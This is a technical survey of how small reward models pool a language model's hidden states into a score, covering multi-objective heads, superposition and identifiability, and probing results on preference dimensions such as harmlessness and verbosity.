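# Multi-objective preference representation and gradient conflict in small reward models

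## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers of language models cannot ask people to judge every response, so they use these scores instead, mainly in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In RLHF, an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights until its responses get higher scores.

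People usually judge responses on more than one criterion, but a single score doesn't show which criteria determined it. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. One response says in a sentence that they generate energy, while the other says at some length that they make proteins. RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gives the first response 1.23 and the second −0.92. The ranking is right, but the first response is both more accurate and more concise, and the scores don't show which of these differences produced the gap.

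### From text to one vector

A tokenizer first splits the prompt and response, joined end to end, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens then go through the encoder, the language model that processes them. It is usually a pretrained transformer without its word-predicting output layer. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. The encoder outputs a list of hidden states, one vector per token, all of the same length *d*. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds its model on a 4-billion-parameter encoder for text, images and video, with a *d* of 2,560.

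Three hundred tokens give three hundred vectors, and the score needs one. Pooling is the step that reduces the list to a single vector, the pooled representation **h**. A small final layer, the head, turns **h** into the score. In the standard design the head is linear:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_{x,y}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and **w** a list of *d* weights. The head multiplies each coordinate of **h** by its weight and adds up the results. Put geometrically, **w** is a direction, and the score measures how far **h** lies along it. Two responses whose vectors differ only at right angles to **w** get exactly the same score, however different they are otherwise.

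Making the head deeper helps only slightly. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 64.8% across six multimodal benchmarks for a two-layer head and 64.0% for a linear one. Nearly all the processing that distinguishes good responses from bad ones happens in the encoder, before the head.

There are three common ways of pooling. Decoder-only models, which include most current language models, use the last token's vector by default. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's vector draws on the whole text.

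The second way uses a special classification token and comes from BERT, an older family of models in which every token attends to every other. BERT places this token at the front of every input and uses its vector after the last layer as a summary of the sequence (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). This does not work in a decoder-only model, where the first token has nothing earlier to attend to and so ends up with the same vector for every input. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, with a learnable classification token in front of the input, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.301 on one data set and 0.000 on another. With the last token, it reached 0.853 and 0.866. These tasks were text classification, not reward modelling, but the obstacle would be the same.

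Mean pooling, the third way, averages all the hidden states. Because every token counts equally, this dilutes any signal that is active in only a few tokens, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out. For example, it would dilute the signal from one dangerous sentence in a long, otherwise harmless answer.

The last token looks like a safe default for decoder-only encoders, but it isn't always the best choice. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model with four kinds of pooling and got the best accuracy from the last token throughout training. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, did worst. Even the end-of-sentence token, one position after the last word, did clearly worse than the last word. They suspect that the base model had never learned to use that token in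 pretraining. Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between the last token (64.8%) and the mean (64.6%), and *RELISH* (2026), a paper on predicting numbers with language models, cites work in which the mean did better.

There is less evidence from very small models. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tested two bidirectional encoders, with 150 and 400 million parameters, using an ordinary classification head on either the classification token or the mean. Both options did worse than a fill-in-the-blank format, in which the input contains two responses and the model predicts which one belongs in the blank. Pan gives no figures for that comparison. The format also differs from the design above because the two responses share one input and neither gets its own score. Pan acknowledges that the models' results on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, are therefore not directly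 comparable with those of models that score each response alone.

### Learning from comparisons

Most preference data consist of comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. To learn a score from such labels, developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It makes the probability that response *a* beats response *b* a logistic function of the score difference:

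$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Suppose the two scores are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first response. The gap of 2.15 between the two mitochondria answers corresponds to about 90%.

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the worked example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the first response and 1.31 if the annotator preferred the second. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 73%, and a score of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another.

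The size of the correction depends on how wrong the model was. If the annotator agreed with the model, the loss pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the annotator disagreed, it pushes the scores towards each other, and eventually past each other, with a gradient of magnitude 0.73. The gradient passes back through the head and **h** to the encoder's weights. Harmlessness comparisons and helpfulness comparisons update the same weights and may push them in opposing directions, which is called gradient conflict.

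Researchers often evaluate reward models by their preference accuracy and calibration. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the response that people chose gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match actual ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked calibration by plotting accuracy against the difference between the two responses' scores. Models trained only on helpfulness followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident.

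Accuracies in this field look low to a newcomer. The 7-billion-parameter model of Cheng and colleagues, trained on both criteria, reached 73.0% on helpfulness and 72.5% on harmlessness. Part of the reason is disagreement over the labels. Researchers at Anthropic, which collected the labels, agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

### How data record a preference dimension

A preference dimension is one criterion by which people judge responses, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or verbosity. Data sets record these dimensions in two different ways, and the method used limits what can be learned from the data.

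HH-RLHF, the data set that Bai and colleagues collected, separates comparisons for helpfulness from those for harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training a model for harmlessness means treating the picked reply as the rejected one. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.

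Each pair in HH-RLHF thus has one label on one dimension, so the labels don't show how often the more helpful of two replies is also the more harmful. The prompt alone often reveals which criterion applies, because one subset contains requests for help and the other contains provocations. A reward model trained on both subsets may learn something like "if the user is asking for a bank robbery plan, reward refusal", which is useful but is not the same as weighing two criteria against each other on one response.

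The other way is to rate each response on several scales. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) generated four responses to each of 10,459 prompts and had about 200 annotators rate every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After filtering, 37,120 rated responses remained. Annotators rated each response independently, so the workload grows linearly with the number of responses, rather than quadratically as it would if they compared every pair.

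Ratings of the same response on different dimensions overlap a good deal. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer and in its successor, which *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness measure nearly the same thing, while verbosity is nearly unrelated to either. A model can therefore predict all five attributes well without having learned five different things.

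UltraFeedback also stores several ratings per response, but they come from GPT-4 rather than people. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe its scales as instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and an overall score, each from 1 to 5. Developers commonly convert these ratings into pairwise comparisons, using either the overall score or the average of the other four. This discards the separate dimensions and the size of the rating gap, so a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

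### One score or one per dimension

The simplest way to handle several preference dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, is to pool all the comparisons and train the model to output a single score using the Bradley–Terry loss. How much harmlessness counts relative to helpfulness then depends on the mix of data, and this trade-off is only implicit in the model's parameters.

Alternatively, a reward model can give each dimension its own score. The weight vector **w** becomes a matrix with *k* columns, one for each dimension, and the head returns *k* numbers from the same **h**. If the data contain ratings, training can minimise the squared error between predicted and actual ratings, without needing comparisons. Wang, Dong and colleagues did this for nine attributes with a 13-billion-parameter encoder. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used 19 objectives with an 8-billion-parameter encoder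 already trained with Bradley–Terry to produce a single score. They froze the encoder and fitted only the linear layer.

Ranking two responses still takes one number, so the model has to combine the *k* scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered a fixed weighted sum too rigid, because safety should weigh heavily when a prompt invites harm and hardly at all when it asks for help with mathematics. They added a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt's own vector as input and produces non-negative weights that sum to one. They also subtracted a verbosity penalty from each score, because most of their objectives correlated strongly with length.

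Separate scores make the trade-off visible and adjustable, unlike a single score, but they do not widen **h**. All *k* columns multiply the same vector, so no head can recover information that the encoder left out.

### Small reward models

"Small" has no agreed meaning for reward models. Bai and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, while *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, treats 7 billion as the low end and 72 billion as the high end. Here, a small reward model is one with up to about 3 billion parameters. This cutoff is a convention, but it includes many released models, such as the 0.6-, 1-, 1.7- and 3-billion-parameter models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

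The reason to use a small reward model is to reduce the compute needed for scoring. An ordinary reward model needs one full pass through the encoder for each response, so compute grows linearly with the number of candidates, as Yang and colleagues confirmed by measurement. With sixteen candidates per prompt, the number used in the best-of-n tests of *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), it needs sixteen passes. RLHF also requires a score for every response sampled during training, but that scoring ends when training ends. Pan stresses that a reward model that filters or ranks outputs at inference costs money on every query for as long as the system runs.

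What small models lose is less clear. On best-of-n tests in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 68.4 on helpfulness and 69.1 on harmlessness, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 76.5 and 75.8. But the 0.6-billion-parameter model also beat an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scored 63.1 and 59.9, so size is not the only factor. Benchmark accuracy may also understate the loss. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores by making outputs longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. Neither model counts as small here, so it is only a reasonable guess that the problem gets worse below 3 billion parameters.

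Helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to fit together into such a model. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one scored far below chance on the other, which makes sense if a flat refusal is the most harmless reply to a request and also the least helpful. Training on both fixed this. For a small encoder, it remains open whether one pooled representation can hold several preference dimensions in a form that a linear head can use, and whether training on them together makes the model worse at any of them than training on that one alone.

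## What it means for one vector to hold several preferences

A pooled representation **h** can hold a preference dimension such as harmlessness in three senses, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the next. The information may be present in **h**, meaning that some function of the vector, however complicated, separates harmful responses from harmless ones. It may be linearly readable, meaning that a linear head can separate them. Or the final score may depend on it, so that a response scores lower if it becomes more harmful but is otherwise unchanged.

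A linear head can fail even when **h** contains the information it needs. Suppose **h** has two coordinates. The first is +1 if the request is dangerous and −1 if it is innocent. The second is +1 if the response complies and −1 if it refuses. Together they determine whether the response is right. But two responses to the same prompt share the first coordinate, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference then depends only on the second coordinate and its weight, so the head scores compliance higher on every prompt or refusal higher on every prompt. If half the requests are dangerous, its accuracy is no better than chance. A linear head would need a third coordinate containing the product of the first two, and only the encoder can supply it. The preference models of Bai and colleagues did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness after training on both, so their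 encoders presumably computed something like this product.

### When scores can vary independently

With *k* linear heads on one vector of length *d*, the weights form a matrix **W** with *k* columns, and the scores are

$$\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{h}$$

If the columns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then every combination of *k* scores has some **h** that produces it. If one column is a weighted sum of the others, its score is the same weighted sum of their scores for every response. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* linearly independent directions, so if *k* exceeds *d*, the scores obey at least *k* − *d* such linear constraints.

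The smallest interesting case has three heads and two coordinates. Place the heads in the plane at 120 degrees to each other:

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = (1,\,0),\quad \mathbf{w}_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \mathbf{w}_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a reward model scores a two-dimensional vector **h** by taking its dot product with each of three heads, (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The heads add up to the zero vector, so the three scores add up to zero for every **h**. The vector (2, 0), for example, gets 2, −1 and −1. If the heads stand for helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, no rewrite of a response can raise all three scores, even if people agree that it is better in all three respects. Adding a constant to each score changes their sum but still doesn't let them rise together. Adding a third coordinate to **h** and the heads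 does, if training moves the heads out of the plane.

Independence is a minimum requirement, and heads that barely meet it work badly. Suppose two heads of length 1 lie in a plane, and a vector must score +1 on one and −1 on the other. The vector needs a length of about 1.4 if the heads are at right angles, but about 11.5 if they are 10 degrees apart. When heads are nearly parallel, the encoder must therefore produce a much larger difference between responses to get the same difference in scores.

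### What the number of coordinates rules out

ArmoRM, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, has the largest *k* of the reward models described so far, at 19. The table compares 19 with the widths of some small language models that could serve as encoders. Most of the widths come from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The width of OPT-125M, an older GPT-style model from Meta, comes from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026).

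| Encoder | Parameters | Width *d* | Coordinates per rating if *k* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 768 | 40 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 576 | 30 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 960 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1,024 | 54 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1,536 | 81 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 2,048 | 108 |

The narrowest of these models has a vector of 576 coordinates, so the number of heads alone would not constrain the scores until there were 577. If a small reward model does badly on helpfulness and harmlessness together, a shortage of coordinates is not the cause.

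The count doesn't show that the encoder has computed anything relevant to harmlessness, or that the heads end up pointing in usefully different directions. Real responses may also produce vectors that vary along far fewer than *d* directions, which researchers can check with a principal-component decomposition. Width is also a poor guide to capacity. SmolLM2-1.7B has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, according to *SmolLM2* (2025). A Qwen 3 model with 30.5 billion parameters has the same width, but twice as many layers and 128 alternative sub-networks, of which it uses eight at a time. The two models give a linear head the same number of coordinates, but there is no reason to expect those coordinates to contain the same information.

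### More features than coordinates

An encoder's vector also has to represent much more than preference scores. It may record that the response is in French, contains code, cites a source or apologises. Interpretability researchers call such properties features. They commonly assume that each feature has a direction in the vector space and that **h** is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is active. Text surely has more than 576 features worth recording.

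Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has coordinates if few of them are active at once. They called this superposition. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two coordinates and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a coordinate each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

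Representing five features as directions in a plane causes cross-talk, where an active feature changes the readings for the others. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the rest are 144 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along each direction gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. The network of Elhage and colleagues could remove this cross-talk because its last step subtracted a small amount from each reading and set anything negative to zero. When they stopped setting negatives to zero, storing more features than coordinates never helped the network. A linear head doesn't set negatives to zero either, so the cross-talk affects the score.

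Superposition can even destroy information. Suppose that three features, rather than three heads, have directions at 120 degrees in a plane. If all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and **h** is zero, just as it is when none are active, so any kind of head gives the same output in both cases. This arrangement works only if the three features almost never occur together.

How often features occur together matters more than how many there are. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes interference when one of two features is active from interference when both are. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, the frequency of the first kind grows in proportion to *p* and that of the second in proportion to *p*². Two such features that each appear in 1% of texts appear together in only one text in 10,000. In toy models, interference developed between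 features that rarely occurred together but not between features that often did.

A vector must be wider if its features have to be read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a vector must be to store *m* features of which at most *s* are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a width proportional to *s* log(*m*/*s*) is enough. If a linear head must recover each feature, the necessary width grows roughly with *s*² log *m*. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width needed when any decoding method is allowed, and roughly quadruples it when the decoding must be linear.

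Their proof assigns random directions to the features and makes the vector wide enough that any two directions overlap by less than ε/*s*, which keeps the total cross-talk below ε. For 10,000 on-or-off features and an ε of 0.5, which is just enough to tell on from off, about 590 coordinates are enough if two features are active at once, and about 3,700 if five are. The first figure is close to the width of SmolLM2-135M, and the second is larger than the width of any model in the table. These widths guarantee success in the worst case, so a trained encoder may need fewer coordinates. It also doesn't need to make all 10,000 features readable to a reward head, which only has to recover a few preferences.

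Every response has some degree of helpfulness and verbosity, so these preference dimensions can't share coordinates the way features that rarely occur together can. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that features tend to get cleaner directions when they are often active, important or required to be accurate, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with less loss of accuracy. This suggests that an encoder trained on preference data would keep broad qualities such as helpfulness fairly separate. A narrow vector is more likely to poorly represent specific, uncommon flaws, such as a wrong dosage in a medical answer. This is an inference from toy models and theory, not a measurement of reward models.

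A head can measure a feature accurately even when that feature overlaps with another, because the head need not point in the same direction as the feature. Garg and colleagues separate a feature's representation vector, the direction it adds to **h**, from its probe vector, the direction along which a head measures it. For an accurate measurement, a feature's probe vector must be nearly at right angles to the representation vectors of the other features. For example, if helpfulness adds (1, 0) to **h** and length adds (0.6, 0.8), a head with weights (1, 0) would add 0.6 to a long answer's helpfulness score because of its length. A head with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for helpfulness and 0 for length.

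ArmoRM's verbosity penalty works on the same principle. It subtracts a multiple λ of the verbosity score from each score. Because all the scores are linear in **h**, this replaces each head **w** with **w** − λ**w**ᵥ, where **w**ᵥ is the verbosity head, and turns **w** away from verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose λ separately for each score so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. This criterion is cruder than the one in the example because, if longer answers really are more helpful on some prompts, the correction also removes part of the true signal.

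### What pooling does to a local flaw

Everything so far takes **h** as given, but pooling decides how much of the encoder's output gets into it. With mean pooling and a linear head, the score of a response equals the average of the scores that the head would give to each token's vector:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t\right)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_t$$

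Suppose that one token out of 200 is a serious flaw, such as the wrong digit in a dosage, and that it lowers that token's score by 10. The response's average score then falls by 10/200 = 0.05, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would choose the correct version over the flawed one 51% of the time. In a response of 20 tokens, the same flaw would lower the score by 0.5, and the prediction would be 62%. Adding harmless text to an answer therefore reduces the effect of a flaw on its score.

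The calculation assumes that the flaw affects only its own token's vector, but attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, so their vectors can reflect the flaw too. If the flaw is the 50th of 200 tokens and the encoder marks all 150 later tokens as part of a flawed answer, three quarters of the vectors in the average reflect it. The better the encoder passes this information to later tokens, the less mean pooling dilutes it, which may be why Yang and colleagues measured hardly any difference between the mean and the last token.

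Last-token pooling has the opposite weakness. It leaves out the flawed token's vector, so information about the flaw can reach the scoring head only if attention has carried it to the last position. In each attention head (a unit inside the encoder, unrelated to the scoring heads), the last token gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights would give the flawed token 1/200, the same dilution as in the mean. To get half of the total weight, the flawed token needs a match score about 5.3 higher than each of the others, because weights are proportional to the exponential of the match score and e^5.3 is about 200. The encoder has to learn which tokens should get that much weight. It can also move the information in stages, with one layer carrying it to an intermediate token and a later layer carrying it to the last.

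Small encoders have fewer attention heads for detecting flaws in different parts of a response. SmolLM2-135M has 270 heads, nine in each of its 30 layers, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version has 768. A response with several unrelated flaws in different places, such as one affecting accuracy and another affecting safety, places more demand on these heads than a response with one flaw. But heads also differ in what they have learned, so these totals only suggest a possible bottleneck.

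### ArmoRM: nineteen ratings from a frozen encoder

ArmoRM is a real case in which presence, readability and use are separate. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give a training objective that adjusts the encoder and the linear layer together, but in practice they kept the encoder frozen. The encoder came from a single-score Llama-3 reward model that some of them had trained earlier with other colleagues. They ran the training responses through it, saved the last token's vector for each one, and fitted the 19 columns with a standard linear regression solver on a CPU.

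This makes the linear layer a set of 19 probes. The information it uses to predict honesty or code readability was already in the vector, even though nobody had trained the encoder to predict those ratings separately. Evidently, after training on a single score, the pooled representation still contains more information than the one number the head extracts from it.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no accuracy for any of the 19 ratings, so the layer might predict some well and others hardly at all. The ratings also represent fewer than 19 distinct preferences. Helpfulness appears twice, rated by human annotators for HelpSteer and by GPT-4 for UltraFeedback, because the two groups of ratings followed different instructions. Five more ratings concern computer code, and several are scores for overall quality.

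The frozen encoder also limits the evidence ArmoRM provides about interference. Each column has its own weights, and the regression error for one rating doesn't depend on any other column, so fitting verbosity can't worsen the fit for harmlessness. Gradient conflict can arise only if the encoder is trained too.

Ranking responses by several ratings requires weighting those ratings. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a related model that lets each user set the weights. The model is a linear head with ten outputs on the last hidden state of Mistral-7B. A user's preference is a direction in the space of ratings. For example, (0.8, −0.6) means 0.8 times helpfulness minus 0.6 times verbosity. Suppose one response is rated 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another is rated 60 and 40. For a user who cares only about helpfulness,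 the first response ranks higher, 70 to 60. Under (0.8, −0.6), the scores are 20 and 24, so the second ranks higher.

For any fixed choice of weights **v**, though, the result is an ordinary single score:

$$\mathbf{v}^\top(\mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v})^\top\mathbf{h}$$

The weights **v** combine the ten heads into one head with direction **Wv**. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, a response that is 6 points more helpful and 8 points more verbose than another gets the same score. Both differences can be read from the vector, but they cancel in the score and so do not affect the ranking. Whatever the weights, a single score cannot represent some patterns of preference, such as cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

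ArmoRM's gating network makes the weights depend on the prompt. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten sets of comparisons, leaving the encoder and the linear layer unchanged. Its input is the vector at the prompt's last token, which requires no extra computation because that token can't attend to the response that follows it. The model multiplies these weights by ratings that depend on the response, which supplies the kind of product missing from the toy example of dangerous and innocent requests.

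On RewardBench, ArmoRM with the gate scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that had supplied its encoder. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 87.8% to 92.2% on safety, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Since the encoder was the same, its vectors already contained the information behind these gains, but the original head did not use it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having 19 ratings, because the gate is a non-linear network and the new layers learned from additional data, either of which could have helped by itself. A run with the same ratings and fixed weights would have separated these explanations, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not report one.

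### Why comparisons do not name the axes

The coordinates of **h** usually have no meaning of their own, so there is little reason to expect one to represent helpfulness and another harmlessness. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to such a vector and undo it in the weights that follow, which changes the coordinates but not the model's output. For example, applying the same rotation to **h** and **w** leaves the score **w**ᵀ**h** unchanged.

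Preference data similarly don't determine the score on each dimension. Suppose that annotators weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally and report only which response is better overall. An advantage of 5 on one dimension and 1 on the other then leads to the same choices as an advantage of 3 on each. Because the choices depend only on the sum, a model with two outputs could divide it between them in infinitely many ways that fit the data equally well, and a good fit would not justify calling either output helpfulness.

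Richer answers from annotators only partly identify the objectives behind them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) analyses annotators who can prefer either option, call the two equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. In its model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum and spread of the differences between the two options across objectives. With two objectives, this is enough to recover both, except for the scale of their disagreement and which is which. With three or more, infinitely many solutions fit, because the objectives can rotate around the direction in which all of them increase equally without changing the answer probabilities.

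For example, suppose one response beats another by 1 on helpfulness, ties on honesty and loses by 1 on harmlessness, so the differences are (1, 0, −1). Rotating them by 30 degrees around the direction (1, 1, 1) gives about (1.15, −0.58, −0.58), which puts the first response ahead on helpfulness and behind on the other two. Both sets of differences add up to zero and have the same spread, so they predict the same answers. Even unlimited data of this kind couldn't show whether the two responses were equally honest. The theorem assumes that utilities are linear in known features, and Drago and colleagues did not test it on language-model reward models. But the ambiguity comes from what the annotators are asked, so a better encoder wouldn't remove it.

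Separate labels for each dimension remove the freedom to rotate the vector. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings train one output and its verbosity ratings train another, so mixing the two outputs would make both predictions worse. HH-RLHF has comparisons instead of ratings, and its helpfulness and harmlessness pairs can also train separate outputs.

Sparsity might determine the axes without labels. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers vectors built from a large dictionary of features, at most *K* of which are active in any one text. If the texts cover the possible combinations of features well enough, an efficient alternative dictionary must either match the original or need at least 2*K* features to describe some text. A rotated set of axes could therefore be recognized by the larger number of features it needs. The argument suits specific features such as an apology or a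 citation, which are absent from most responses. Ratings such as helpfulness and verbosity apply to every response, so they would still need labels.

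## What probes find in trained reward models

MRMBench, a benchmark by Huo and colleagues, tests whether a linear classifier can read six preference dimensions (harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) from a reward model's pooled representation. The full results cover 35 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Only five have 3 billion or fewer, and several of those have scores that look like guessing.

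### From ratings to probes

Each task uses individually labeled responses rather than comparisons between two responses. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades responses from 0 (no harm) to 3 (severe harm), and the other labels come from HelpSteer's ratings. Huo and colleagues merged the grades in two ways. The easy set has two labels per dimension. For helpfulness, ratings of 3 and 4 count as helpful and lower ratings count as unhelpful. The hard set has three labels per dimension, with a helpfulness rating of 2 counting as partially helpful. Each task has between 9,829 and 14,735 training responses, chosen to make the labels more balanced, and about 1,000 test responses.

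Huo and colleagues test a reward model by freezing it and training a linear classifier to predict labels from the last layer's vector at the end token of each response. They train the classifier for one pass through the data in batches of 128, or roughly 80 to 115 updates. They also tried earlier layers in two models, one with 2 billion parameters, and the last layer did best.

The six tasks overlap. Wang and colleagues found that HelpSteer's four narrower ratings together account for 73% of the variance in helpfulness, so a classifier can score well on helpfulness partly by detecting correctness.

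### Two billion parameters beside eight billion

GPM-Gemma-2B and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B come from the same developers, so they are the closest the results come to a comparison by model size. The table shows the accuracy of these two models and three others on the easy set, in percent. The last row is the share of the most common label, calculated from the published training counts.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Average |
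|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| GPM-Gemma-2B | 74.0 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 70.5 | 90.9 | 82.1 | 74.6 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | 68.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 69.2 |
| Commonest training label | 53.1 | 58.2 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 86.6 | 75.2 | 67.0 |

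The two GPM models differ by 5 points on average, and harmlessness accounts for more than half of that. The 8-billion-parameter model leads by 16.9 points on harmlessness, 7.3 on helpfulness and 6.5 on correctness. Its lead is 0.2 points or less on complexity and verbosity, and the smaller model is slightly ahead on coherence.

Other models fit the pattern for harmlessness. All eleven reward models with 8 billion parameters score between 81.5% and 90.9%, while the four with 2 or 3 billion score 74.0% or less. But all eleven come from the Llama 3 family, which may explain their advantage as much as their size does. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma baseline scores only 70.2%.

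The paper describes its baselines inconsistently. The main text describes them as reward models trained on preference data, and the conference version adds that the data were open-source, but the captions of the full results describe them as models not trained on preference data. The captions are probably right, because the baselines have the names of general-purpose models released by Meta, Google and Mistral, and the discussion contrasts LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model built on it. If so, an 8-billion-parameter model not trained to score responses still has more readable information about harmlessness (80.4%) than the best small reward model (74.0%).

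### Scores that look like guessing

RM-Gemma-2B's scores on the easy set are nearly the same as those of two unrelated models. A 3-billion-parameter reward model built on OpenLLaMA matches it to within 0.2 points on every dimension. UltraRM-13B has almost the same six numbers in a different order, with the scores from correctness to verbosity one column too far to the left and the helpfulness score at the end, which looks like a copying error. These matches suggest that all three classifiers gave every response the same label, because encoders from different families would be very unlikely to make the same number of mistakes on six tasks otherwise.

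Huo and colleagues don't publish the test sets' label shares, so the suspicion that some classifiers always guess one label can only be partly checked. On all six dimensions, the suspect accuracies are 1 to 14 points higher than the most common label's share of the training data. One would expect this if the researchers balanced the training data but not the test data, which come from the original validation splits. RM-Gemma-2B also gets 71.7% for helpfulness on both the easy and hard sets, where the label "helpful" covers the same ratings. For harmlessness, it gets 54.5% on the easy set and 45.5% on the hard set. These add up to 100%, as they would if one classifier called every response harmful and the other called every response harmless.

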